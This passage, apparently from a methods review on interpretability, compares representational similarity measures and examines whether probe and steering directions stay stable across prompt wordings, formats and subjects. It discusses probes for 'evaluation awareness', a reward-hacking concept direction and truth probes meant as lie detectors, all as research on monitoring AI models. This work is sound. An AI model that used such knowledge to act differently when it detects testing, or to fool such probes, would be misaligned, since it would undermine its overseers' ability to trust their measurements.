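Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each activation space so that the inputs' scores along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions whose scores are uncorrelated with those from the first pair, and so on. The columns of X and the columns of Y each span a subspace of a space with one axis per input, and the canonical correlations are the cosines of the principal angles between these two subspaces. In the example, all the canonical correlations are 1 because stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other turns X into Y.

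This tolerance also makes CCA fail when activations have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps then gives all activations the same score, apart from degenerate cases. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 prompts, for example, a CCA score contains no information about the model. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) reduces the problem by first keeping only enough principal components to explain, say, 99% of the variance.

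To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they checked whether the most similar layer in another copy was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for CCA and its variants. The gap was much smaller in transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well and one version of CCA was among the best.

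Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between X and Y after fitting the rotation or reflection that brings Y closest to X, as McCann did for copies of Pythia-70m. In the example, the best fit leaves Y unrotated, and 40% of the squared length remains unexplained.

Neuroscientists developed representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare patterns of brain activity. It computes the distance between every pair of inputs under each condition, then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank. Mutual nearest neighbours is a more local measure. It finds each input's k closest other inputs under each condition and averages the share of neighbours that the two conditions have in common. For k = 1 the score is 0 in our example, because each statement's closest neighbour has the same truth value in X but the same sentiment in Y.

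The table shows which changes to one of the two conditions leave each measure unaffected. The last row gives the cosine between truth directions for comparison.

| Measure | Unaffected by rotation | Unaffected by uniform scaling | Unaffected by any invertible linear map | Needs the same inputs | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.47 |
| CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
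| SVCCA | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps the same components | Yes | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Yes | Only after normalising both sets | No | Yes | 40% unexplained |
| RSA | With Euclidean or cosine distance, but not correlation distance | Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 (Euclidean) |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Cosine between directions | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |

The results for these four statements range from 0 to 1, and all of them are correct. The two conditions contain the same information in different arrangements and have exactly the same truth direction.

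### High CKA with a moved direction, low CKA with a fixed one

Suppose a context rotates every activation in X by 90 degrees, so that (2, 1) becomes (−1, 2). All dot products between activations stay the same, so CKA, CCA and the mutual-neighbour score are all exactly 1. But truth now lies along the second coordinate. The old truth probe still uses the first, which now encodes sentiment with its sign reversed, so it gets two of the four statements right, which is chance. A context that reversed the truth coordinate for every statement would also leave CKA at 1, because a reversal is a reflection and preserves dot products.

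Because CKA subtracts the column means, it also stays at 1 when a context adds the same vector to every activation. The truth direction stays the same too, but every probe score shifts by a constant. The probe would still rank true statements above false ones, but its old threshold might label all of them true.

Disregarding rotation makes sense when comparing separately trained models, whose axes need not match, but not within a single model, because the later layers have fixed weights that respond to the same directions in every context. One can check for rotation by computing the squared distance between X and Y before and after the best Procrustes rotation. In the 90-degree example, this distance falls from 200% of the squared length of X to zero. A large drop means that the context has rotated the activations, although when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, the fitted rotation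 will remove some of the distance between any two sets.

A low CKA is just as ambiguous, since the two conditions with identical truth directions scored 0.47. Davari and colleagues prove a more extreme version. They take two copies of the same activations and move some of the activations in the second copy a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the dot products within the second copy increasingly depend only on whether each input's activation was moved. When half the activations are moved, CKA approaches f√D, where f is the share of the original variance due to the difference between the means of the moved and unmoved groups, and D is the effective dimensionality defined for the Mahalanobis cosine. With f = 0.01 and D = 25, the limit is 0.05.

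Davari and colleagues tried this on the last hidden layer of an image classifier, using 10,000 training images. They moved the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the altered activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations for one image far enough also lowered CKA. In a conversation, the activations for the statements under discussion may move a long way while the others stay put. CKA could then drop sharply even though a probe still worked on nearly all the statements.

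These manipulations are artificial, and Davari and colleagues say many applications may never encounter them. But evidence from less contrived cases supports the same conclusion. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined the first part of one image network to the last part of another through a single trained linear layer, a technique called stitching. Many stitched networks worked almost as well as the originals, yet CKA differed among the successful ones. They also cite a study of networks that learned tasks in sequence, where CKA stayed constant while accuracy on the earlier tasks fell drastically.

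### The chance baseline of CKA

Two unrelated sets of activations can easily have a CKA of 0.8, even though unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. To see why, let X and Y each have n rows and d columns of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution.

- Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. There are d² entries, so the numerator of CKA is about nd².
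- Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, or about n. Together their squares contribute dn².
- Each of the roughly d² other entries of XᵀX has an expected square of n, which contributes nd².

The denominator is therefore about dn² + nd², and CKA is about

nd² / (dn² + nd²) = d / (n + d)

With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 inputs, this is 0.80. With 100 inputs it is 0.98, and with 10,000 it is still 0.29. The diagonals of K and L cause this. An input's dot product with itself is about 4,096, while its dot product with a different input is typically about 64 in size. Both tables therefore have large entries on the diagonal and much smaller ones elsewhere, and they agree only because they share this pattern.

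Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the baseline. If both sets have effective dimensionality D, the same calculation with unequal variances gives a baseline of D/(n + D) for n inputs. When D is 100, unrelated sets score about 0.09 with 1,000 inputs but 0.50 with 100. Stability tests often use only a few dozen prompts.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show how misleading this can be with real data. They compared the activations of image classifiers with fMRI and MEG brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each picture was paired with the response to a different one. Shuffling lowered uncorrected CKA only slightly for fMRI and not at all for MEG. A debiased version of CKA was near zero for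 all the shuffled data. With the correct pairing, it was slightly positive for fMRI and still near zero for MEG.

The debiased version sets the diagonals of K and L to zero. It then replaces the numerator of CKA, and both sums in the denominator, with the following estimate:

[ Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣK)(ΣL) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n − 2) · Σᵢ kᵢlᵢ ] / ( n(n − 3) )

Here ΣK and ΣL are the sums of all entries of the two tables, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of their i-th rows. The first term compares the tables as before, and the other two have the effect of centring them once the diagonals are removed. The numerator is zero on average for unrelated activations, so individual scores can be slightly negative.

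### Calibration by shuffling

Debiasing formulas exist only for some measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any of them. They shuffle the rows of Y, which breaks the pairing of inputs but leaves everything else intact, and recompute the score. They repeat this at least 200 times and take the 95th percentile τ of all the scores, including the observed score s. The calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), where 1 is the maximum score; if s is below τ, the calibrated score is zero. For example, an observed CKA of 0.85 with a threshold τ of 0.81 becomes 0.21. If the inputs come in groups, such as several questions on each topic, the shuffling has to preserve the grouping.

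The correction also handles the inflation that comes from reporting only the best match. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated activations, the best raw score rose steadily as they added layers, and calibrating each pair separately before picking the best did not remove the inflation. The correction instead applies the same shuffle to all layers of the second model, finds the best match again, and repeats this with new shuffles, so that the observed maximum is compared with maxima that arise by chance.

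For a stability test within one model, though, a CKA score above chance is weak evidence of stability. The model is processing the same question in both conditions, so the score is almost guaranteed to exceed the shuffled level. A more useful reference is the CKA between two versions of the prompt that differ only in some harmless way, such as a synonym in the instructions. It serves the same purpose as the split-half ceiling does for a single direction.

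### Whether models converge

Calibration has changed the evidence on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, the activations of different networks, even those of text and image networks, become more alike as the networks grow, and approach a shared statistical model of reality. But larger models also have wider activations and more layers, both of which raise uncorrected similarity scores.

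Gröger and colleagues repeated the original test with 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 combinations of a language model and a vision model, using the best layer pair for each combination. They then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
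| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (smaller set of models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Debiasing alone left a correlation of 0.65, presumably because it does not correct for choosing the best layer pair. The trend in mutual nearest neighbours hardly changed. The chance level for this measure is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here, and does not depend on the model's width.

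Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They also tested a version of CKA that responds only to the distances between very close inputs. Almost no similarity remained after calibration, so the models place the same inputs close together but not at the same distances. The evidence against global convergence is less conclusive, because linear CKA keeps a correlation of 0.45 and its calibrated scores are still above chance for all 204 combinations. Some global similarity therefore exists, even if it does not clearly grow with scale.

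Neither hypothesis is about directions. Two models could agree on every input's neighbours and have truth directions at any angle to each other.

### Choosing the inputs and the measure

A similarity score also depends on the inputs. *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* compared open models with about 7 billion parameters on Winogrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The similarities between models on one dataset only weakly predicted those on the other, with an average correlation of 0.34. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) reports the same problem for 64 vision models on 23 datasets, where CKA varied most for pairs of models with middling average scores. A claim that a context leaves activations unchanged therefore needs to be tested on inputs from the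 subject matter it covers.

The measures also disagree with one another. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt note in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* that popular measures give different answers even to the basic question of whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Measures that share invariances can disagree too. On Winogrande, Klabunde and colleagues used four measures that are all unaffected by rotation and scaling, and the average correlation between their results was 0.35.

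*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison so far, runs 24 measures through six tests, such as whether a measure separates models trained on correct labels from models trained on random ones. CKA ranked first overall for language models, but eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. The language models were BERT, its variant ALBERT and SmolLM2-1.7B, all fine-tuned for classification, and the benchmark used mostly their last layers.

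CKA ranked first overall but not on every test. For BERT on film reviews, it detected how far apart two layers are very well, with a correlation of 0.96. The test most relevant to features checks how well a measure separates models that rely to different degrees on a planted shortcut in the text. CKA scored 0.38 on that test, where 1 is perfect separation, while the best measures, all based on nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. None of the six tests checks whether a feature has kept its direction.

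A suitable measure is unaffected by changes that are compatible with the claim being tested, and is affected by all others. If the claim is that an existing probe or steering vector will keep working in the same model, a rotation would refute it. CKA and all its relatives are unaffected by rotation, so the suitable measures are the cosine between directions, with its ceiling, and a direct test of transfer or steering. If the claim is that two separately trained models arrange their inputs in the same way, rotation doesn't matter, and Procrustes distance or debiased CKA is appropriate, with calibration if the researcher picks the best layers. For the weaker claim that both models contain the same information in linear form, CCA is suitable if there are far more inputs than coordinates, and stitching also checks whether the second model can use the information from the first. Mutual nearest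 neighbours is suitable for claims about which texts a model represents as similar.

CKA can still save work in a stability test. It needs no labels, so a researcher can compute it at every layer to see where a new context changes the activations most. Those layers are good places to start measuring directions, but a high score at another layer does not show that its feature directions are stable.

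## Testing across prompt wordings and formats

Prompt wording is the easiest condition to change, because the test needs no new model, subject matter or labels. If a direction represents "this is a test", it should hardly matter whether the prompt describes an audit or a benchmark.

### Crossing the wordings

The items stay fixed in this test, and only the words around them change. Noël wrote six short texts that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and placed the same tasks after each. One evaluation text describes a supervised trial with human monitors. One deployment text describes a private chat, and another describes an agent partway through a longer job. Pairing every evaluation text with every deployment text gives 36 contrasts, each with its own direction:

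dᵢⱼ = Eᵢ − Dⱼ

Here Eᵢ is the average activation on the items after evaluation text i, and Dⱼ is the average after deployment text j. The researcher needs only 12 averages to compute all 36 directions by subtraction. Both sides need several wordings because if only the evaluation text varies, every direction contains the same Dⱼ, and the directions will look more alike than they would if both sides varied.

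The items have to match exactly, including invisible characters. In Noël's project, a file once picked up Windows line endings, which changed the text's tokenization and reversed the sign of a headline result.

### What the 36 directions have in common

As reported earlier, Noël's directions had a cosine of 0.9995 between halves of the items and 0.375 between different pairs of texts. Noël also attributes 27.3% of the variance in the 36 directions to a component common to all of them, 39.9% to the choice of evaluation text, and 31.5% to the choice of deployment text. Only 1.3% remains, as expected from the formula, because a direction contains nothing specific to the combination of texts before it is scaled to length one.

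These shares can be checked against the cosine. For directions of length one, the expected cosine is the sum of the shares that two directions have in common. Any one of the 36 can be compared with 35 others:

- 5 have the same evaluation text, so the expected cosine is 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.672.
- 5 have the same deployment text, so it is 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.588.
- 25 have neither text in common, so it is 0.273.

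The average is (5 × 0.672 + 5 × 0.588 + 25 × 0.273) / 35 = 0.375, which matches the measured value. But two research groups that each write their own prompts would share neither text, so the relevant figure for them is 0.27, an angle of about 74°.

Noël averaged activations over all the prompt's tokens, including those of the changing text, but this averaging does not seem to explain the result. Using only the last token gives nearly the same cosines, 0.352 between pairs of texts and 0.984 within a single text.

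These models could still have a stable feature for being tested, despite the low cosine. A private chat and a half-finished agent job differ in many ways unrelated to testing, and a difference of means includes all of them. The common 27.3% could be the feature that researchers want or something else that the six evaluation texts share, such as mentions of supervisors and scores. Noël therefore draws a conclusion only about the extraction method, not about whether models represent being evaluated.

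### How wording reversed a trend

Researchers have used such directions to score each model for "evaluation awareness". The score is the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, on 400 prompts labelled as testing or deployment. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found that the score rises with model size, while Manek (2026) found that it falls.

Noël used all 36 directions to compute the score for four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba. The three rows below use the same evaluation text and differ only in the deployment text.

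| Deployment text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Across the 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so a researcher who picked only one pair could, in good faith, have reported either trend.

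Correlations over four points are noisy, though, and Noël calculates that noise alone would produce both signs for every evaluation text with probability 0.83. Splitting the scoring prompts in half and fitting each of the 36 slopes twice gives better evidence. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.776, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. So the slope depends mostly on the wording, not on which prompts were sampled. Both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, although 67% and 83% of the pairs, respectively, gave a positive trend.

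### Why more items do not help

The usual response to a noisy measurement is to collect more items. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests in 1972, can tell a researcher whether this will work. Its main quantity is the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in the models' relative scores that comes from lasting differences between the models. For k wordings and n blocks of items, it is

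Eρ² = σ²(model) / [ σ²(model) + σ²(model × wording)/k + σ²(model × item)/n + σ²(residual)/(kn) ]

The model × wording term measures how much the differences between models change from one wording to another. A wording that raises every model's score equally does not add to this term, because the differences stay the same.

Noël's published coefficients imply rough values for these terms. If σ²(model) is 1, the model × wording term is about 46, the model × item term about 3.4 and the residual about 5. With one wording and one block of items, the coefficient is 1 / (1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5) = 0.018. Unlimited items would remove the last two terms but leave the 46, so the coefficient would only reach 1/47, or 0.021. Unlimited wordings, with the study's four blocks of items, would give 1 / (1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54. Reaching the conventional requirement of 0.80 would also take more items, but adding items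 barely raises the coefficient until there are many wordings.

The rankings show the same problem without any formula. The smallest Qwen2.5 model ranked first under 11 of the 36 pairs, and the largest under 14.

The 36 pairs contain only six texts per side, so it would also be a mistake to count them as 36 independent wordings. Noël's coefficient for the full design is 0.257 when the calculation accounts for this reuse of texts, and 0.629 when it treats the pairs as separate draws.

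The exact values come from four models and don't hold for other families. When calculated the same way, the coefficient for a single pair of texts was 0.012 for Qwen2.5, 0.067 for Qwen3 and 0.263 for OLMo-2. But in all three families the model × wording term was larger than the model × item term, by a factor of 13.4 in Qwen2.5, 7.7 in Qwen3 and 2.1 in OLMo-2.

### Were the wordings contrived?

Noël's texts are more elaborate than a typical one-line instruction, and strange enough prompts can make a measurement look unreliable. Noël replies that the correlations published by Chaudhary and colleagues and by Manek both fall inside the range that the 36 pairs produce, so the set includes what researchers already do.

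This reply is weaker than it looks because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 covers nearly every value a correlation can take, so almost any published result would have fallen inside it. The two studies also used different models, and Noël acknowledges that their slopes were not directly comparable. A better defence is that each text describes a plausible situation, and the published method gives no basis for preferring the private chat to the agent job.

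The objection does hold for the size of the effect. As Noël concedes, the share of variance due to wording depends on which wordings are tested, and six near-synonyms would have given a smaller share. A paper that reports such a share should therefore include the wordings it used.

### When the wording cancels out

Some directions hardly change with the prompt. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). A language model wrote 1,000 stories for each concept in a pair. The team gave Qwen3-8B the stories in five formats, including the bare story, the story as a user's message and the story as the assistant's reply. The average cosine similarity between directions from different formats ranged from about 0.92 to 0.97.

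The formula dᵢⱼ = Eᵢ − Dⱼ explains most of the difference from Noël's result. Scherbakov and colleagues put the same words around the stories on both sides of the contrast, so if a format shifts all activations by the same vector, the subtraction removes the shift. They also averaged only over the story tokens. In Noël's experiment, the words that change are on only one side and distinguish a test from ordinary use, so their effect remains. The format still made some difference to the story directions, since a cosine of 0.92 is an angle of 23°, while separate halves of the stories gave cosines of at least 0.994.

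Researchers therefore need to state which words a stability test varies. Changing the chat template around a fixed contrast is a much milder test than rewriting the contrast, and passing the first is weak evidence that a direction would pass the second.

A low cosine can also result from too few items rather than from wording. With only eight stories per side, two directions for the same concept had a typical cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, about the same as Noël's figure for different framings. These directions still separated new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93. With 128 stories per side, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

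### When the format stands in for the feature

Format is a more serious problem when it differs between the two classes. In the 400 prompts that Noël used for scoring, the "testing" class consists of multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" class consists of real users' requests. A classifier that only counted words told the two classes apart with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction that responds to multiple-choice formatting would score well on these prompts even if it carried no information about evaluation.

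In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by collecting both evaluation prompts and ordinary requests in structured and free-form versions. The evaluation prompts came from standard benchmarks, which are structured, and a dialogue benchmark, which is free-form. The ordinary requests came from real users, and another model rewrote them as benchmark questions to produce the structured versions. Devbunova first trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests. At layer 24, it classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluation and none of the free-form evaluation prompts. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark structure, had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not style.

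A second probe, trained on all four groups, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the free-form evaluation prompts. Devbunova takes this as evidence that a probe can learn the purpose of a prompt once format no longer predicts the label. That may be right, but the test prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources, for instance by the style of the dialogue benchmark. Testing it on a fifth source, absent from the training data, would help settle the question.

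### Function vectors across formats

The same issue arises for directions that represent a task. A model that reads "hot: cold, big: small, clean:" will usually continue with "dirty", having worked out the task from the examples. This ability is called in-context learning. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of the activations that carries the task. They examined attention heads, the components of each layer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones, as follows:

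1. Record each head's average output at the last token of prompts with correct examples.
2. Run the model on prompts whose example answers have been shuffled, replacing one head's output with its average from step 1.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer, and rank the heads by the result.
4. Add up the average outputs of the top heads. The sum is the task's function vector.

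In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, adding the function vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in prompts with no examples. Todd and colleagues then tried 20 other templates, with different labels and separators. With these templates, adding the vector raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%, again in prompts with no examples. They concluded that function vectors are robust to the form of the input.

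A larger change of format can greatly change a function vector's direction. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested seven relations, including antonym, synonym and cause–effect, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. It used 50 prompts for each relation in each format and tested four models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and two from Qwen2.5. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open questions and multiple choice. Within one type of format, their average cosine in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.90. The difference between formats remained when the multiple-choice answer was a word instead of a letter.

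The cosines do not establish Opiełka and colleagues' inference that function vectors contain no format-independent concept that a linear method could find, because a function vector is a sum of whole outputs, with no baseline subtracted. Suppose nine-tenths of its squared length comes from the format and one-tenth from the relation, and that the relation's part is the same in every format. If the parts for different formats are perpendicular, and those for different relations are too, then two relations in one format have a cosine of 0.9, while one relation in two formats has a cosine of 0.1, even though its own part is unchanged. Subtracting each format's average over the seven relations before taking the cosine would distinguish this case from a real change in the relation's part.

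One of their own experiments suggests that multiple-choice and open prompts share something useful. They took a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into open English prompts with disrupted examples. For the best head, this raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23. The largest gain from open to multiple-choice prompts was only 0.02.

### Concept vectors and the steering trade-off

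Opiełka and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to search for heads that do keep the concept across formats. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts, and checked whether pairs with the same relation had higher cosines regardless of format. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. The table shows how many heads the two rankings have in common among the top K. The last column shows the overlap expected from random selection, which is K² divided by the number of heads in the model.

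| Model | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 50 | K = 100 | Chance at K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The top heads in the two rankings differ, which supports the claim of two mechanisms. Further down, the rankings overlap about three to seven times as much as expected by chance, so the separation is incomplete.

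Concept vectors group prompts by relation much more than function vectors do. The search selected heads for this property, so steering is a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mix examples of two tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating into French, and tried to steer the model towards the first task. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation of "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which continuation's probability rose most when they added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

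| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | start of a French word, +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector also encodes the format of the prompts it came from. The one from multiple-choice prompts makes the model open a bracket, as if to name an option. This example makes the concept vector look better than it usually is, because its gains were generally smaller than those of a function vector from the matching format. Concept vectors also have very little effect in a prompt that contains no examples of the task, so they seem able to strengthen only a task that the prompt already suggests.

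Some concepts may have no format-independent vector. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of Llama 3.1, found that concept vectors for the same verbal relation had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions. The vectors for "previous" and "next" instead grouped by surface properties, such as whether the items were letters or words.

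### Evidence that prompts share a mechanism

Other experiments find more in common between prompts. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from examples and from written instructions, such as "map a country to its capital city". Of the top 20 attention heads for each method, only 4 were the same in Llama 3.1 8B, and 7 in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Random selection would give less than one on average, so the mechanisms overlap in part. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, but for some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so the gain is not clear evidence that the two vectors carry different information.

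Steering also works when the wording changes within one broad format. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =", and tested every ordered pair of templates in six models. Each vector was the difference of means between prompts with and without examples. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a vector from another template lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on the tasks where steering worked best. The largest loss in that model was 17.6 points, for translation into Spanish. The cosine between two templates' vectors barely helped predict transfer, explaining at most a further 1.1% of the variance in accuracy once the task was known. Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and steering strengths, which makes transfer look somewhat easier than it would be with settings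 fixed in advance.

The clearest case of shared subspaces comes from arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces on questions about months, weekdays and hours, and on plain sums such as "6+8=". Around layers 16 to 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces for the answer rose well above that for random subspaces. Random subspaces are a lenient baseline, because training started every subspace inside the directions of highest variance, where unrelated subspaces would also overlap.

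Swapping activations between prompts gives stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspaces from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Copying from "six months after August" into a sum made the model output 14. Across all the month questions copied into sums, the model gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, and never gave a month. To answer the month question, the model evidently works out 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts the result to a month.

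Just 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons also mattered in prompt templates that Feucht and colleagues had not used to find them. Weekdays fit this account less well, because the model appears to number them with an offset of four that the researchers cannot fully explain. The study also covered only one model.

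This result is compatible with nearly perpendicular function vectors. Feucht and colleagues isolated between 8 and 16 dimensions that carry the sum and ignored the rest of the activation. A function vector includes everything its heads write, so the bracket and the language of the answer affect it as much as the task does. To find out whether a feature survives a change of format, a researcher should first isolate the part of the activation that carries the feature, then compare that part across formats.

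### How many wordings a test needs

Two wordings are enough to refute a claim that a direction does not depend on wording, provided that each has a high split-half ceiling. Supporting such a claim, or comparing models, requires more wordings.

Noël estimates that ranking models with a coefficient of 0.80 takes about 9 wordings. This assumes that the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, with a spread of 0.102. The spread was only 0.023 after averaging over wordings, so the assumption is generous. For OLMo-2, Noël measured the differences between models instead of assuming them, and the estimate was 10 wordings. A stricter calculation for Qwen2.5, which treats the two sides of the contrast separately, requires 56 evaluation texts.

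The variance shares also give an estimate of how many texts are needed for a reproducible direction. Suppose two groups each write k new texts per side, as varied as Noël's, and average all the resulting directions. Averaging divides the text-dependent variance by k, so the expected cosine between the two averages is about 0.273 / (0.273 + 0.714/k). That is 0.28 with one text per side, 0.70 with six, 0.79 with ten and 0.90 with 24.

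About ten wordings per side, including at least one real change of format, such as from multiple choice to open questions, is therefore a reasonable starting point when the wording creates the contrast. Researchers can then estimate the variance components from their own results to check whether ten was enough. When the surrounding words are the same on both sides, as in the story experiments, a few formats are usually enough. In either case, the paper should report the result for every wording, because an average would hide a change of sign like the one in Qwen2.5.

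## Testing across subject matter: the dispute over truth directions

Researchers have tested truth across subject matter more than any other feature, partly because true and false statements are easy to collect and a reliable lie detector would be useful. Their conclusions range from a universal truth direction to a separate direction for every task. They disagree more about what their measurements imply than about the measurements themselves.

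### The transfer table

The test requires several labelled datasets on different subjects. The researcher trains one probe on each dataset, then scores every probe on held-out examples from every dataset. With seven datasets, this gives a table of 49 scores. The 7 on the diagonal come from testing each probe on its own subject, and the other 42 measure how well the probes transfer to different subjects. A second table gives the similarity between each pair of probe directions. Finally, the researcher trains one probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on the one left out.

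A transfer score is hard to interpret without the score of a probe trained on the target dataset. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers from small sets of neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The probe for general-knowledge questions had an AUROC of 0.702 on its own dataset and 0.809 on biomedical questions. The second score is higher because the biomedical dataset is easier, since the probe trained on it scored 0.969. That biomedical probe was the best on its own subject and the worst on the other two, at 0.626 and 0.646, so a probe's score on its own subject is a poor guide to how well it will transfer.

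Transfer can also work in one direction only. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), probes predicted the outcome of a model's check on its own answer. A probe trained on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, scored 0.934 on trivia questions, while the trivia probe scored 0.587 on MNLI. The cosine between the two probes was 0.132, but cosine is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this asymmetry.

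Scores far below 0.5 need separate treatment. A probe that scores 0.5 on a new dataset ranks the examples no better than chance, while one that scores 0.1 ranks them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The first problem found with truth probes was this kind of reversal.

### Negated statements

Early truth probes learned from affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann tried such probes on negated statements, and the probes failed. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, put the loss at roughly 20% of accuracy. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler offered an explanation the same year. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

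t·g + t·p·q

where g is a general truth vector and q is a vector whose sign depends on polarity, meaning whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Among affirmative statements, the truth direction is g + q. Among negated ones, it is g − q. If q is longer than g and perpendicular to it, these two directions are more than 90° apart, and a probe trained on one kind will tend to rank the other in reverse.

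*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.415. If the two directions have equal length, the part that reverses under negation (q) has about 2.4 times the squared length of the part they share (g). Adding the two directions cancels q, and the resulting general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements.

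A dataset with only affirmative statements cannot separate g from q, however large it is. Unlabelled methods don't avoid the problem either. In the same study, the largest component of the true–false differences in pairs of both polarities had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-dependent direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

### The reversal depends on the layer

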